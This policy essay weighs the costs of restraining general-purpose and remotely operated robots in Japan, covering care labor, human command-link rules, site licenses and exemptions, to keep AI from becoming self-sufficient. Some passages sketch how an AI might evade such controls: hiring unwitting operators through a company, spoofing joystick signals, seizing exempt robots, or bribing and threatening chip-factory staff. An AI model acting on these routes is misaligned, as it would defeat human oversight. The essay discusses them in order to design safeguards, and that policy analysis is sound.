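Japan's transport ministry has commissioned trials in which an operator in one remote cab manages an excavator, a bulldozer and a roller, according to Construction Briefing's *Nishio leads on remote operation trials*. Japanese contractors commonly estimate that a remotely operated excavator does about 60% as much work as one with a driver on board. At that rate, an operator would have to keep two machines busy to save any labor, though keeping drivers away from landslides can justify the lost output.

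Remote forklifts could also save labor by letting drivers work in another warehouse during their frequent waits for the next truck. Logisteed, a Japanese logistics company, planned a trial for November and December 2025 using ordinary forklifts fitted with cameras and motors on the levers. Similar plans have failed before. In 2021 the American startup Phantom Auto agreed to supply Mitsubishi Logisnext with software for driving forklifts from thousands of miles away, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Forklift Driving Becomes a Desk Job in Phantom-Mitsubishi Deal* (2021). Phantom Auto closed in 2024 after failing to raise more money.

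People who can't easily leave home operate the robots at the Dawn café in Tokyo. Some have disabilities and others look after an elderly relative around the clock, according to SoraNews24's *Tokyo cafe staffed by robots piloted by paralyzed and otherwise housebound people* (2025). The café had more than 60 operators, according to TheSmartLocal Japan's *DAWN Avatar Robot Cafe*, and ZME Science reported that they are paid.

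Needing one operator per robot is no drawback when many of the operators would otherwise have no paid job. About 1.3 million people in Japan want work but aren't looking because of illness, injury or old age. If a tenth of them worked half-time through robots at half the speed of a person on site, they would add the equivalent of about 32,000 full-time workers. The jobs would matter a great deal to them, but the total is small compared with the 430,000 full-time care workers Japan will need to add by 2040.

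### A stranger in the kitchen

Restraints on general-purpose robots would apply to NEO, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X as saying that NEO works by itself by default and that owners can schedule a remote employee for chores it doesn't know. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a person in another room was operating it and took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. By August 2026, 1X still hadn't specified which chores would need a person, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

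The Robot Report suggests that 1X should treat remote operation as the product, with workers miles away running humanoids in homes, hotels and care facilities. Spread over five years, the robot costs $4,000 a year, and a full-time operator at Manila pay adds $3,600 a year. A Japanese care worker earns about $24,000 a year, so on paper the robot would break even if it worked about a third as fast. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, so it can't lift a resident or do most cooking.

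### Why so few people work this way

It is odd that the best-known example of remote labor employs only about 60 people if such labor is so cheap. One explanation is that robot bodies aren't good enough yet. A human mind directs a remotely operated robot, so weak AI can't be the main reason it takes eighteen times as long as a person to carry a trowel. This supports Lee's view that bodies will hold robots back for a long time, but it isn't a clean test because the operator also works with poor senses. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), which studies remote robots for the care of older adults, notes that most systems provide only sight and sound. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new NEO hands that sense touch. Onboard software could use those readings directly, but an operator would need special gloves to feel anything, so the same body might work better under AI than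 under a person.

Delay depends on distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so sending a command from Manila and getting a picture back takes at least 0.03 seconds, and from Canada at least 0.1 seconds. Real networks and video processing add more. Surgeons in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg in 2001, but they had a dedicated line and colleagues at the bedside. Delay hardly matters for stacking cans, but it matters a lot if a resident's knees give way.

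Dropped connections are harder to tolerate. Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* reports that the café's robots sometimes lose their bearings and spin in circles, and presents this as part of the charm. But a robot that loses contact with its operator while moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair has to finish the movement safely by itself, so even a robot built for human control needs some ability to act without it.

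Waiting becomes a problem when robots share an operator. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to rescue a single robot learning four small handling tasks. From this it estimates that an operator shared by ten such robots would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time. Robots would still sometimes have to wait. If they needed help at random times, about a quarter of calls in the most demanding task would come while another robot also needed help. A shop can leave a fallen bottle for a minute, but a nursing home would need spare operators to avoid such delays.

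Privacy worries buyers of home robots most. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early customers must agree to let employees see inside their homes through the robot's cameras. Owners can keep NEO out of certain rooms, and 1X may be able to blur people in the picture. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that defenders of the idea compare the operator to a cleaner or plumber. Critics reply that a robot's cameras can be hacked, unlike a plumber's eyes. In a nursing home, the operator would have to watch people being washed, and blurring them would make the job impossible.

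Liability is unsettled too. If an operator in Manila using a robot breaks a nursing home resident's hip in Nagoya, the family might blame the home, the operator's employer, the robot's maker or the network provider. Insurers have few past cases to base premiums on.

The job can also be hard on operators. Tesla pays people $25 to $48 an hour to steer its humanoids in seven-hour shifts, and some report back pain and severe motion sickness, according to DigiconAsia. The pay is far more than a Japanese shop clerk earns, so Tesla must be paying for the recordings rather than for cheap labor.

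### Operators train their replacements

The recordings are the main weakness in the safety argument. Each time a person guides a robot through a task, the robot can store what its cameras saw and how its joints moved, and developers can use that data to train AI to do the task. Telexistence (2026) announced that every remote session improves its model and that human help will shrink as a result. It has also partnered with the AI company Physical Intelligence to automate the operators' remaining work, which consists of rescues such as standing up a fallen bottle. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* finds that, outside fields such as surgery and nuclear cleanup, the need for training data is the core justification for using remote operators.

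Progress has been slower than these plans suggest. In 2022 Telexistence said its robots worked without help 98% of the time, according to the South China Morning Post, and three years later the reported figure was about 96%. The two figures may measure different things, but they don't suggest that operators were becoming unnecessary. The next machines are supposed to need operators less. Telexistence (2025) plans to put an AI-driven humanoid in Seven-Eleven's Japanese shops in 2029, and News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores* describes a rival that could arrive in 2027.

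Even before full automation, saving more labor also means leaving fewer people able to stop the AI. Suppose robots working at half human speed did the work of 30 million people in the AI supply chain. With one operator per robot, they would need 60 million operators, who could stop the AI by taking off their headsets. With ten robots per operator, the number falls to 6 million, and with fifty, to 1.2 million. The operators might not even know they were working for an AI, since an AI with money could hire them through an ordinary company.

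A country with millions of remotely operated robots would have built most of what restraint was meant to delay, because owners can replace the operators with software.

### Keeping the human in the loop by law

A government could forbid companies to train AI on operators' recordings. Compliance would be hard to check, because companies need to keep some footage to investigate accidents and could easily send copies abroad. The ban would also remove the main reason companies pay for remote operation, and many of the services might disappear as a result.

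Developers also have other sources of data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to find its way around cluttered homes from videos of people, with no robot demonstrations. Token Runner notes that in September 2026 Figure reported that its robot's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes rose from 9% to 56% when it was trained on human video first. Figure was testing its own product, but it counted any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure. The robot still needed some data for each task, so a ban on recordings would probably slow developers without stopping them.

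A stricter rule would require a human command link, meaning that the robot's motors would move only on signals from a device that a person was using. A chip in the robot would check each signal. RAND researchers have proposed similar mandates for human control. The rule would have to define what counts as a command, because an operator who presses "clean the room" once an hour has little control over the robot. An AI could also get around the rule by imitating a joystick's signals or paying someone to hold the joystick.

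How much Japan would give up depends on how many robots the rule let each operator control. The government wants 700,000 care robots by 2040, and each would have to do about 60% of a full-time job to meet its goal. If each operator controlled one robot at a time and worked as fast as a care worker would in person, the robots would need 420,000 full-time operators. That is almost the number of care workers the robots were meant to make unnecessary, so hiring the operators in Japan would free up almost no workers.

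Hiring remote operators abroad could cost Japan less than raising pay at home, but enough operators would be hard to find. If the robots worked at a third of a care worker's speed for about ten hours a day, Japan would need 1.26 million operators. At $300 a month, they would cost about ¥680 billion a year. The robots would add ¥1.4 trillion at the price Waseda University expects for AIREC. The total of ¥2.1 trillion is well below the ¥3.6 trillion Japan would need to fill the gap by raising pay. But 1.26 million is roughly two-thirds of the number of people who work in the Philippines' entire outsourcing industry. Few of them speak Japanese, and demand on that scale would push up their wages. There is also no robot yet that can do the lifting and bathing.

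Allowing ten robots per operator, the limit that a reader of Understanding AI proposed, would sacrifice much less of the labor saving. Ten robots working at half human speed do the work of five people, so with one operator, four-fifths of the saving would remain. But the robots would have to run themselves nearly all the time, and only the chip that checks for a human would stop them from running without one. Every employer paying for operators would have a reason to want that chip removed.

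## Can rules cover AI supply chains and exempt care and household robots?

A government could restrict only the robots that would help AI survive without people, instead of requiring a human operator behind every robot. Most of the benefit to people would come from robots in nursing homes, private homes and fields. To become self-sufficient, AI would need robots in mines, chip factories, power plants and data centers. A rule that kept general-purpose robots out of those industrial sites, but did not restrict them elsewhere, might keep most of the safety while giving up much less of the benefit.

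Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes a similar appeal about AI in general. It proposes banning only systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and argues that people would "lose surprisingly little".

Judged by lost robot labor alone, a rule limited to AI supply chains looks very good. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If 30 million of them keep AI running, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, they are less than 1% of the total. Going without 10 million robots that each do half a worker's work would cost an economy the size of Japan's about 4.5% of its output a year. If the rule withheld only 1% of those robots, the direct loss would be about 0.05% of output a year. Cutting the probability of extinction by less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough to offset five years of that loss. This estimate leaves out any slowdown in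 AI itself, which could cost far more, though some supporters of restraint would welcome it.

### Who works in the AI supply chain

Nobody has counted the jobs such a rule would protect, but rough figures exist for the main parts.

**Chip factories.** The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the chip industry employed just over 2 million people in 2021, including designers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Machines already do most of the routine work. In the Asterisk debate, Lee guessed that chip factories still need people mainly because machines sometimes break, including at night.

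**Data centers.** The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, forecast that about 2.3 million people would design, build and run them by 2025. Construction takes the most labor. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 6,000 workers in 2025, many of them electricians and pipefitters. A finished site needs far fewer people, who replace failed servers and look after the cooling.

**Power.** The International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024, including those in oil, coal and gas. If 20 million of them produce and deliver electricity, and data centers use about 2% of it, roughly 400,000 work to supply data centers.

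These figures add up to a little under 5 million people, and many of them make chips for cars or run servers for banks. Cotra's guess is several times higher. If she is right, most of the people AI depends on work further up the supply chain, in mines, chemical plants, machine-tool factories and ports, which a rule about chips, data centers and power wouldn't cover.

### What it would cost short-staffed industries

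The industries such a rule would cover are short of workers too. The IEA finds the energy sector's worst labor shortages among electricians, pipefitters, power-line workers and nuclear engineers, in a workforce that is older than average. The engineers' society IEEE PES (2025) estimates that the world will need 450,000 to 1.5 million more power engineers by 2030. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that TSMC lacks workers for its new factories and is turning to higher pay, robotics and AI.

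However, these employers can afford raises that no Japanese nursing home could. TSMC's 90,000 employees receive an average of $136,000 in pay and benefits, which costs the company about $12 billion a year, a tenth of its 2025 revenue. A 50% raise for everyone would take another 5% of revenue. Labor matters even less in building a large data center. If 6,000 builders work for two years at $150,000 a year each, they cost $1.8 billion, while the campus and its chips might cost $50 billion. Doubling the builders' pay would raise the total by less than 4%.

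Money can't produce electricians quickly, though, since an apprenticeship takes four or five years. In the meantime, AI companies would get many of their extra workers by outbidding other employers. An electrician who moves to a data center for twice the pay is no longer rewiring hospitals and old apartments, so the rule would also mean higher repair bills and longer waits for ordinary customers.

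The rule would also be hardest on Taiwan, Korea and Japan, which make a large share of the world's chips and chip materials and have shrinking working-age populations. An exemption for nursing homes would help their old people, but the rule would still restrict some of their most valuable exporters.

### RAND's rules for each place

The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues has the most detailed scheme for matching rules to places. It arranges safeguards in a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. For example, a robot that malfunctions should park itself in a corner until someone collects it. Security against tampering and hacking comes next. Laws are at the top, including liability for makers, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest machines.

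How strict the laws should be depends on what the robot can do and where it is. A robot vacuum could work in homes and offices under very few rules. It would need more rules around vulnerable people or on a military base, and it shouldn't enter a military command center. More capable robots would face tighter rules everywhere. In all civilian settings, Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed robots run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

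They borrow another principle, least functionality, from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. A robot that never handles objects would have no arms, and one that only cleans floors would have a small processor.

Several of their sample rules would affect care and household robots:

- Elder-care robots might have a limited range of motion and a weak grip, so that they don't pinch people while lifting them.
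- Housekeeping and gardening robots might have a speed limit.
- AGI could not run the software that moves a robot. Narrower AI, trained for navigation and particular tasks, would do that instead.
- AGI could not write or install such software unless a person authorized and supervised it.

Vermeer and colleagues concede that few if any of these limits would leave robots just as useful to their owners, because the abilities that help an owner also help an attacker. In elder care, for example, Japan most needs robots for lifting, bathing and toileting, which take strength and reach. A robot with a weak grip and short reach could still serve meals and tidy rooms, but a retired neighbor can often do that too.

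The ban on AGI would also make care robots somewhat less useful. A woman with dementia may ask for "the other one" and mean her late husband's cardigan. A robot needs fairly general intelligence to work that out.

The scheme mainly targets robot hijacking rather than self-sufficient AI, and the two dangers need different exemptions. Exempting homes would keep much of the protection against a self-sufficient AI but lose most of the protection against hijacking.

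### Exemptions in the American robot ban

The U.S. ban on new foreign-made robots shows how a government can write exemptions. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models, citing among other dangers that someone might "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC (2026)). According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the ban covers machines that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds, and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. It exempts cars, trains, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Skadden's *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) also lists mobility aids as exempt.

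The government has partly exempted care from its rules but deliberately included household robots. According to Sidley, one reason was a security flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of these robots.

Chipmakers soon asked for relief, including Intel, which uses driverless carts to carry silicon wafers and supplies between machines (Tom's Hardware, *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*). Intel worried that its machines would miss equipment updates, which could slow American chip production (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). On October 22 the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to prevent disruption for its customers (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*).

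Intel's carts are specialized robots, so a rule for AI safety wouldn't cover them. But any chipmaker that wanted humanoids could make the same argument, and a government that cares about its chip supply would find it hard to refuse. It would face political pressure to exempt the factories the rule was meant to cover.

Other exemptions followed quickly. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the first approvals under the ban went to four Husqvarna lawn mowers. By late November the FCC had exempted 71 companies from its bans on foreign robots, drones, routers and power inverters, after they promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* notes that makers have to commit to moving production to the United States to get these approvals,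 so exemptions are part of how the policy works. They would not serve a safety rule in this way, because a robot that helps to run a chip factory is just as worrying if it was made in the United States.

### The same hands in the kitchen and the server hall

An exemption for care and household robots assumes that they would be of little use elsewhere. That is true of a patient hoist but much less true of a general-purpose robot. A nursing home resident weighs more than most parts a data-center technician lifts by hand, so a robot strong enough to lift one is strong enough for much of the technician's job.

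Software moves between settings even more easily. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict a robot's next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word, so training a model to handle laundry can help it handle cables. The paper also notes that companies such as Physical Intelligence and Unitree have released some of their resources openly, so a chip factory wouldn't need a care company's permission to use them. Robbins (2026) testified to Congress that the new generation of robots is already at work in places including chip factories, logistics networks and farms.

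Cleanrooms are a partial exception. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and a household robot with a fabric cover would shed a lot of dust. But people shed dust too, and they work in cleanrooms by wearing sealed suits, which a humanoid robot could also wear.

### What exempt sales would pay for

Sales of care robots to nursing homes would help companies build better robots for chip factories, even if the care robots never left the nursing homes. If Japan bought the 700,000 care robots it wants by 2040 at ¥10 million each, the makers would take in ¥7 trillion. A tenth of that would fund ¥700 billion of research.

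They would also learn to make robots more cheaply. Adding 700,000 to the roughly 54,000 humanoids made since the start of 2025 would double cumulative production almost four times. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, roughly as it has for solar panels, a robot's cost would fall by more than half. If the 700,000 robots each worked ten hours a day, they would generate about 2.5 billion hours of experience a year, which developers could use for training.

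With an exemption this large, restraint would delay the use of robots in the AI supply chain but hardly delay their development, so the robots would be ready when the rule ended or a government broke it.

### Moving or seizing the exempt robots

If each of the 700,000 care robots could do half of a person's job, together they would do the work of 350,000 people, nearly four times the staff of TSMC. At the same rate, the 10 million robots Japan hopes to have in all would do the work of 5 million people, slightly more than the rough count of people who work in chips, data centers and the power supply for them.

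An AI or a government that seized these robots would still have to collect, ship and maintain them. Doing so secretly would be almost impossible, but secrecy might not be necessary after a takeover.

Smaller transfers could happen long before that. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers probably took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. Robots are harder to smuggle because they are bulkier and worth less per kilogram, but under this rule a used care robot could go by truck to a data center in the next town without crossing a border.

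### Where the AI supply chain ends

In the Asterisk debate, moderator Clara Collier said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A bearing factory supplies wind turbines and washing machines, and the same power plant serves a hospital and a data center. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of the work in these less glamorous industries, because few companies would build a specialized robot for each task.

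Data centers are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to define. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes a bill to stop new construction of them. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts at peak and has either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. An inspector could check most of that from the outside, with help from the electric company.

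Other definitions would probably need repeated revision. Drones are much easier to define than "the AI supply chain", yet the FCC had to narrow its ban on foreign drones within two weeks and later exempted toys, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The government also revised its definition of power inverters less than a month after restricting them.

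A rule might not have to cover the whole chain, however. AI needs every essential link, so people could keep their leverage by keeping control of a few. Chip factories and the companies that build their machines are good candidates because they are few, large and hard to copy. Lee pointed out in a comment at Understanding AI that almost every rich country requires a permit for a large factory, and local officials want to know what it is for. A chip factory would be even harder to hide than other large factories.

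### Making the exemption hold

Supporters of an exemption could add safeguards. The table rates five of them against the four problems.

| Safeguard | Same hands and software | Sales improve robots | Robots moved or seized | Unclear supply chain | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bodies | Partly solves | Little effect | Partly solves | No effect | Lifting, bathing, heavy farm work |
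| Fixed bodies | Partly solves | Little effect | Mostly solves | No effect | Most home help, any work across several rooms |
| Licenses for AI supply chain sites | Solves while enforced | No effect | Helps before a takeover | Partly solves | None in care; some at licensed sites |
| Registered locations | No effect | No effect | Helps before a takeover | No effect | Easy sharing between homes or farms |
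| No onboard capacity for large models | Partly solves | No effect | Helps only if outside links are cut | No effect | Flexible work without a connection |

Limiting robots' strength would suit homes better than nursing homes. A robot that can lift only three kilograms could still fold laundry, load a dishwasher and pick strawberries. It could also plug in network cables, so the limit would prevent it from doing heavy repairs but not from working in a server hall.

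Robots with **fixed bodies** could be more useful in care than they seem. An arm on a ceiling rail could turn a resident in bed or lift her into a wheelchair, and it would be harder to steal than a mobile robot because a thief would have to take it down first. But each room would need its own rail, and a home helper's clients live in hundreds of different apartments. Regulators would also have to enforce the line between fixed and mobile robots. Morrison Foerster warns that machines that are nominally fixed but easy to reposition may not qualify for the American exemption.

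**Licenses for sites** are the most useful approach, because there are far fewer chip factories than robots, and an inspector would only have to check whether a general-purpose robot was in a chip factory, not whether someone had designed it for kitchens. The license could allow specialized machines freely and general-purpose ones only for a stated job, such as entering a room full of toxic gas. The weakness, which Intel's waiver exposed, is that the officials who grant licenses would also be under pressure to maintain the chip supply.

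**Registered locations** would make robots harder to steal and quietly resell. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots broadcast their location and status and obey radio signals that bar them from certain places. A robot that stopped working when it left its registered nursing home would be worth little to a thief. But people would have to trust whoever kept the register, and an AI that had taken over could rewrite it.

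**Limits on onboard computing** would not be enough on their own, because a hostile AI with its own data centers could send instructions to a robot with a very small processor, as remote operators already do. The limits would have to be combined with the RAND paper's ban on wireless reception, which exempts authorized human controllers. A robot that obeyed both rules could not run a large model onboard or use one in a data center. It might manage a familiar kitchen, but it would struggle with a frightened resident or a burst pipe, where a general-purpose robot would be most useful.

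None of these safeguards does much about the second problem, that sales of exempt robots fund the development of better ones. Only a limit on the number of exempt robots would, but it would also leave unfilled many of the care jobs that the exemption was meant to fill.

Site licenses for chip factories and the companies that make their machines would probably provide the most safety for the least money. They would not affect nursing homes, farms or nearly any other employer, but they would protect far fewer people's jobs. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, together have about 135,000 employees, and adding their main rivals and suppliers might bring the total to several hundred thousand. If robots did all the other work, an AI would have to bribe, threaten or replace only those people, and it could run on its existing chips for several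 years while it tried.

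## Who would pay for restraint, and would voters accept it?

Most voters would not notice the effects of a rule that required licenses for robots only at chip factories and their main suppliers. They would be much less likely to accept restraint that also covered nursing homes, farms and ordinary factories. Much of the burden would fall on people who are old or who look after someone old, and these people cast a large share of the votes in aging democracies.

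### Losers and winners

The table gives rough numbers for Japan. The groups overlap because many people who look after a frail spouse are over 65 themselves.

| Group | Size | Effect of restraint | When they would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People certified as needing care | 7.4 million | Less help, or later help | When robots work well elsewhere |
| Relatives who provide care | 6.3 million | More unpaid work | When robots work well elsewhere |
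| People over 65 who pay care premiums | 36 million | About ¥1,000 a month, if higher pay fills the gap | When premiums rise |
| Care workers | 2.1 million | Possibly higher pay, but more lifting | When the government funds a raise |
| Robot makers and their investors | Not counted | Lost sales and subsidies | At once |

Frail old people would lose most, because many can't wait for a delay to end. Their relatives would come next. In Japan, 69% of main carers who live with the frail relative they look after are women, and in 64% of these households both people are 65 or older. Japan's economy ministry has estimated that people who combine a job with caring for a relative will cost the economy about ¥9 trillion in 2030, mostly because they get less done at work. Restraint would barely affect that figure, since hardly any robots will be ready to lift or wash people by then, but it could prolong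 such losses in later years, when robots might have reduced them.

Old people would also pay through their care insurance premiums. Filling Japan's care gap by raising pay would cost about ¥2.2 trillion a year more than filling it with robots at the price Waseda University expects for its AIREC model, if such robots worked. People over 65 pay about 23% of insurance costs after user charges, so each would pay roughly ¥1,000 a month on top of an average monthly premium of ¥6,225. They would see the increase because the government deducts the premium from their pensions.

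Workers would gain modestly if restraint kept labor scarce. In a simple model of an economy like Japan's, 10 million robots that each did half a job lowered wages by 2.9% until firms invested in more equipment. Restraint would temporarily protect about ¥140,000 a year of an average Japanese salary of ¥4.8 million. Care workers could gain much more, but only if the government raised their pay.

It is harder to say how much small firms would lose from restraint. The government's roadmap for AI robots sets a target of 2.21 million robots by 2040 for factories that make many products in small batches. According to the roadmap, small manufacturers rarely buy robots now because rebuilding a production line costs too much for the volume they sell. Many would have bought late anyway, so they would lose little from a short delay. Some regions would also lose little. The health ministry's draft labor-saving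 plan for care notes that prefectures differ in how much money and support they give care homes for new technology. A village home in a prefecture with a small budget might have waited years for a robot even without restraint.

Restraint could deny robot makers a large market they hope to win. Japan's AI Robotics Strategy aims for Japanese firms to win more than 30% of a world market that the government expects to reach about ¥60 trillion by 2040. At present, those firms are strong in a different product, industrial robots. An economy ministry briefing from January 2026 puts Japan's share at 66% of the industrial robot market in 2022 but only 12% of the service robot market, which was already more than three times as large. Worldwide restraint might even benefit a maker of welding robots for a few years, because it would keep Chinese humanoids out of factories that now buy robot arms.

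Restraint would help some migrants and could hurt others. It would keep up the demand for foreign care workers and fruit pickers, who earn far more abroad than at home. But foreigners already living in Japan, few of whom can vote, would compete with the newcomers and might face more hostility if voters came to see immigration as something they had to accept in order to do without robots.

Future generations would gain most if restraint prevented human extinction, though they would inherit a slightly poorer country with somewhat more debt. A short delay would be worth it for them even if it reduced the risk only a little, but they can't vote. An 85-year-old Japanese woman can expect to live about eight more years, so she personally has much more to fear from a shortage of carers than from a catastrophe in the 2040s. She may still care what happens to her grandchildren.

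Almost nobody outside the robot industry would notice a loss from restraint for several years. Under the roadmap, small-batch factories and logistics would have 3.8 million robots by 2040 but only 240,000 by 2030. Even a complete halt until 2030 would withhold just 6% of the 2040 total.

### What governments have promised

Japan has made the largest commitment. In *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), published by the economy ministry (METI), the minister confirmed a target of about 10 million robots by 2040 in 18 areas, including food service and health care. The strategy covers "multi-purpose robots", which may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and excludes self-driving cars and drones. Some reports, including Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040*, said the robots would be humanoids, but the minister did not. The ministry clearly expects many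 humanoids, since the January briefing describes the market as centered on them, but it has not published what share of the total they would be.

Some of the 10 million robots wouldn't be general-purpose. Patrolling is one of the first jobs on the roadmap, and a four-legged machine with a camera can patrol without arms. Restraint wouldn't apply to a machine that can't handle objects, so estimates based on Japan giving up all 10 million robots are somewhat too high.

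The target may also be too ambitious. The roadmap's numbers are based on ministries having all the resources they need. The government acknowledges in the strategy that its 2015 and 2019 robot plans led to many trials but less everyday use than it had hoped, partly because too few firms knew how to install robots in new kinds of workplaces and partly because makers never had enough orders. This time it intends to be a steady customer itself, buying robots for disaster response, construction and defense.

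The minister gave Noetra, the company closest to the center of the plan, the job of developing a Japanese foundation model that other companies can adapt to control their robots. Noetra will not build the robots itself, although *Tom's Guide* presents it as responsible for carrying out the whole plan. The national research institute AIST will do supporting research. Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organizations have invested. It plans to develop a reasoning model first, then by fiscal 2028 a model that handles text, images, video and audio, and around fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space. It also plans a computing center with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, due to open in June 2028.

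The Japanese government is paying for a good part of this development. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) reports ¥387.3 billion in aid. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports up to $6.1 billion, more than twice as much, presumably because it includes later years. Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* reports a plan for ¥10.5 trillion of public and private investment, but that figure is less reliable because it comes from a cryptocurrency news site.

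Some of these commitments would be hard to undo. NEDO, the agency that funds Noetra, says in its project summary *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* that the company will release its trained models within Japan while the project is running. The strategy also promises an early open-source version of a Japanese robot model around June 2027. Once many firms have copies, a government that wanted to restrain robot software would have no practical way to get them back.

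Other governments have made looser promises. In 2023 South Korea set a goal of 1 million robots of all kinds by 2030, and in 2025 its industry ministry formed an alliance of companies and universities to develop humanoids. China's industry ministry called in 2023 for mass production of humanoids by 2025. It now has an action plan for AI in robots and other machines, which it treats as a "future industry", according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI in Robotics positioning paper*. The European Union has no target for the number of robots, but its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 offers about €1 billion to spread AI through industry, including robotics. Restraining robots would require Japan to abandon a national policy, whereas the EU would have much less to reverse.

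### Votes and lobbies

People aged 60 and over make up about 42% of eligible voters in both Japan and Germany, and about a third in Korea. In Japan's 2024 lower house election, around 68% of people in their sixties voted, compared with 35% of people in their twenties. By a rough calculation, the over-60s cast half of all the votes. In Korea's parliamentary election that year, turnout for the same age groups was 82% and 52%. The gap was smaller in Germany's 2021 federal election, at close to ten points. Rural voters also have extra weight in Japan's upper house elections, where a vote in the least populated district counts about three times as much as one in the most populated.

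Older voters would not necessarily insist on robots. The issue has never decided a national election, and a party could offer them better-paid human carers instead.

Organized groups may matter more than voters. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake usually organize better than large groups whose members each have little. Noetra's investors are a small group with a lot at stake. They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the builders Kajima and Daiwa House, and Japan's three largest banks. None of the companies on its published list is mainly a care provider, though the insurer Nippon Life owns a care provider. So an exemption for nursing homes would leave most of these investors dissatisfied. Even a rule limited to the AI supply chain would affect Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for chip factories, and the power company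 JERA.

Seventeen Japanese care associations jointly petitioned the government for higher basic fees in 2026. Many of them might accept restraint on robots in return for the money. Care also has powerful advocates in Germany. The church charities Caritas and Diakonie employ more than a million people between them, and the VdK, which campaigns for pensioners and family carers, has more than two million members.

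Farmers are few, but they can defend a benefit effectively. In the winter of 2023–24, German farmers blocked roads with tractors after the government decided to end a tax break on diesel worth less than €500 million a year. The next government restored it in full from 2026. Farmers would probably protest less over restrictions on a robot they have never owned, at least until growers in other countries were using it to undercut them.

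### What people tell pollsters

Nobody seems to have asked people in these countries whether they would give up care robots to make AI safer, and the answers to the most similar questions conflict.

In a 2013 Japanese government survey, 65% of people said they would want carers to use robots when looking after them. In a 2012 EU survey, 60% wanted to ban robots from the care of children, old people and disabled people. Both surveys are old, and many of the Japanese respondents were probably thinking of hoists and sensors. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that voters would accept limits on care robots more readily in Europe than in Japan.

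Limits on automation are popular when they sound like protection for workers. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 85% of Americans favored restricting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people. Lifting frail residents all day arguably meets that description, so even this rule might allow robots in nursing homes.

Worry about AI is weakest in the countries where restraint would cost the most. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a little under 30% of people in Japan and Germany and only 16% in Korea. In a survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Respondents did not have to pay anything for that restraint, so support might fall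 quickly if the question mentioned a higher care premium.

Immigration is the main alternative to robots that doesn't require large raises, but voters will accept only so much of it. In a 2024 poll by the Asahi newspaper, 62% of Japanese respondents supported letting in more foreign workers. But a year later Sanseito, a party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house. A government that restrained robots and also cut immigration would have few ways to fill jobs except higher pay for people already in the country.

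### Why restraint might collapse

Restraint would be easiest to keep while robots worked poorly. It would become harder once nursing homes in a country without restraint had robots that could take someone to the toilet at night, and families elsewhere could watch videos of them doing it. One scandal might then be enough to end it. If residents died in a fire with a single worker on duty, for example, reporters would soon find out that the home had wanted to buy a robot that was legal in the country next door.

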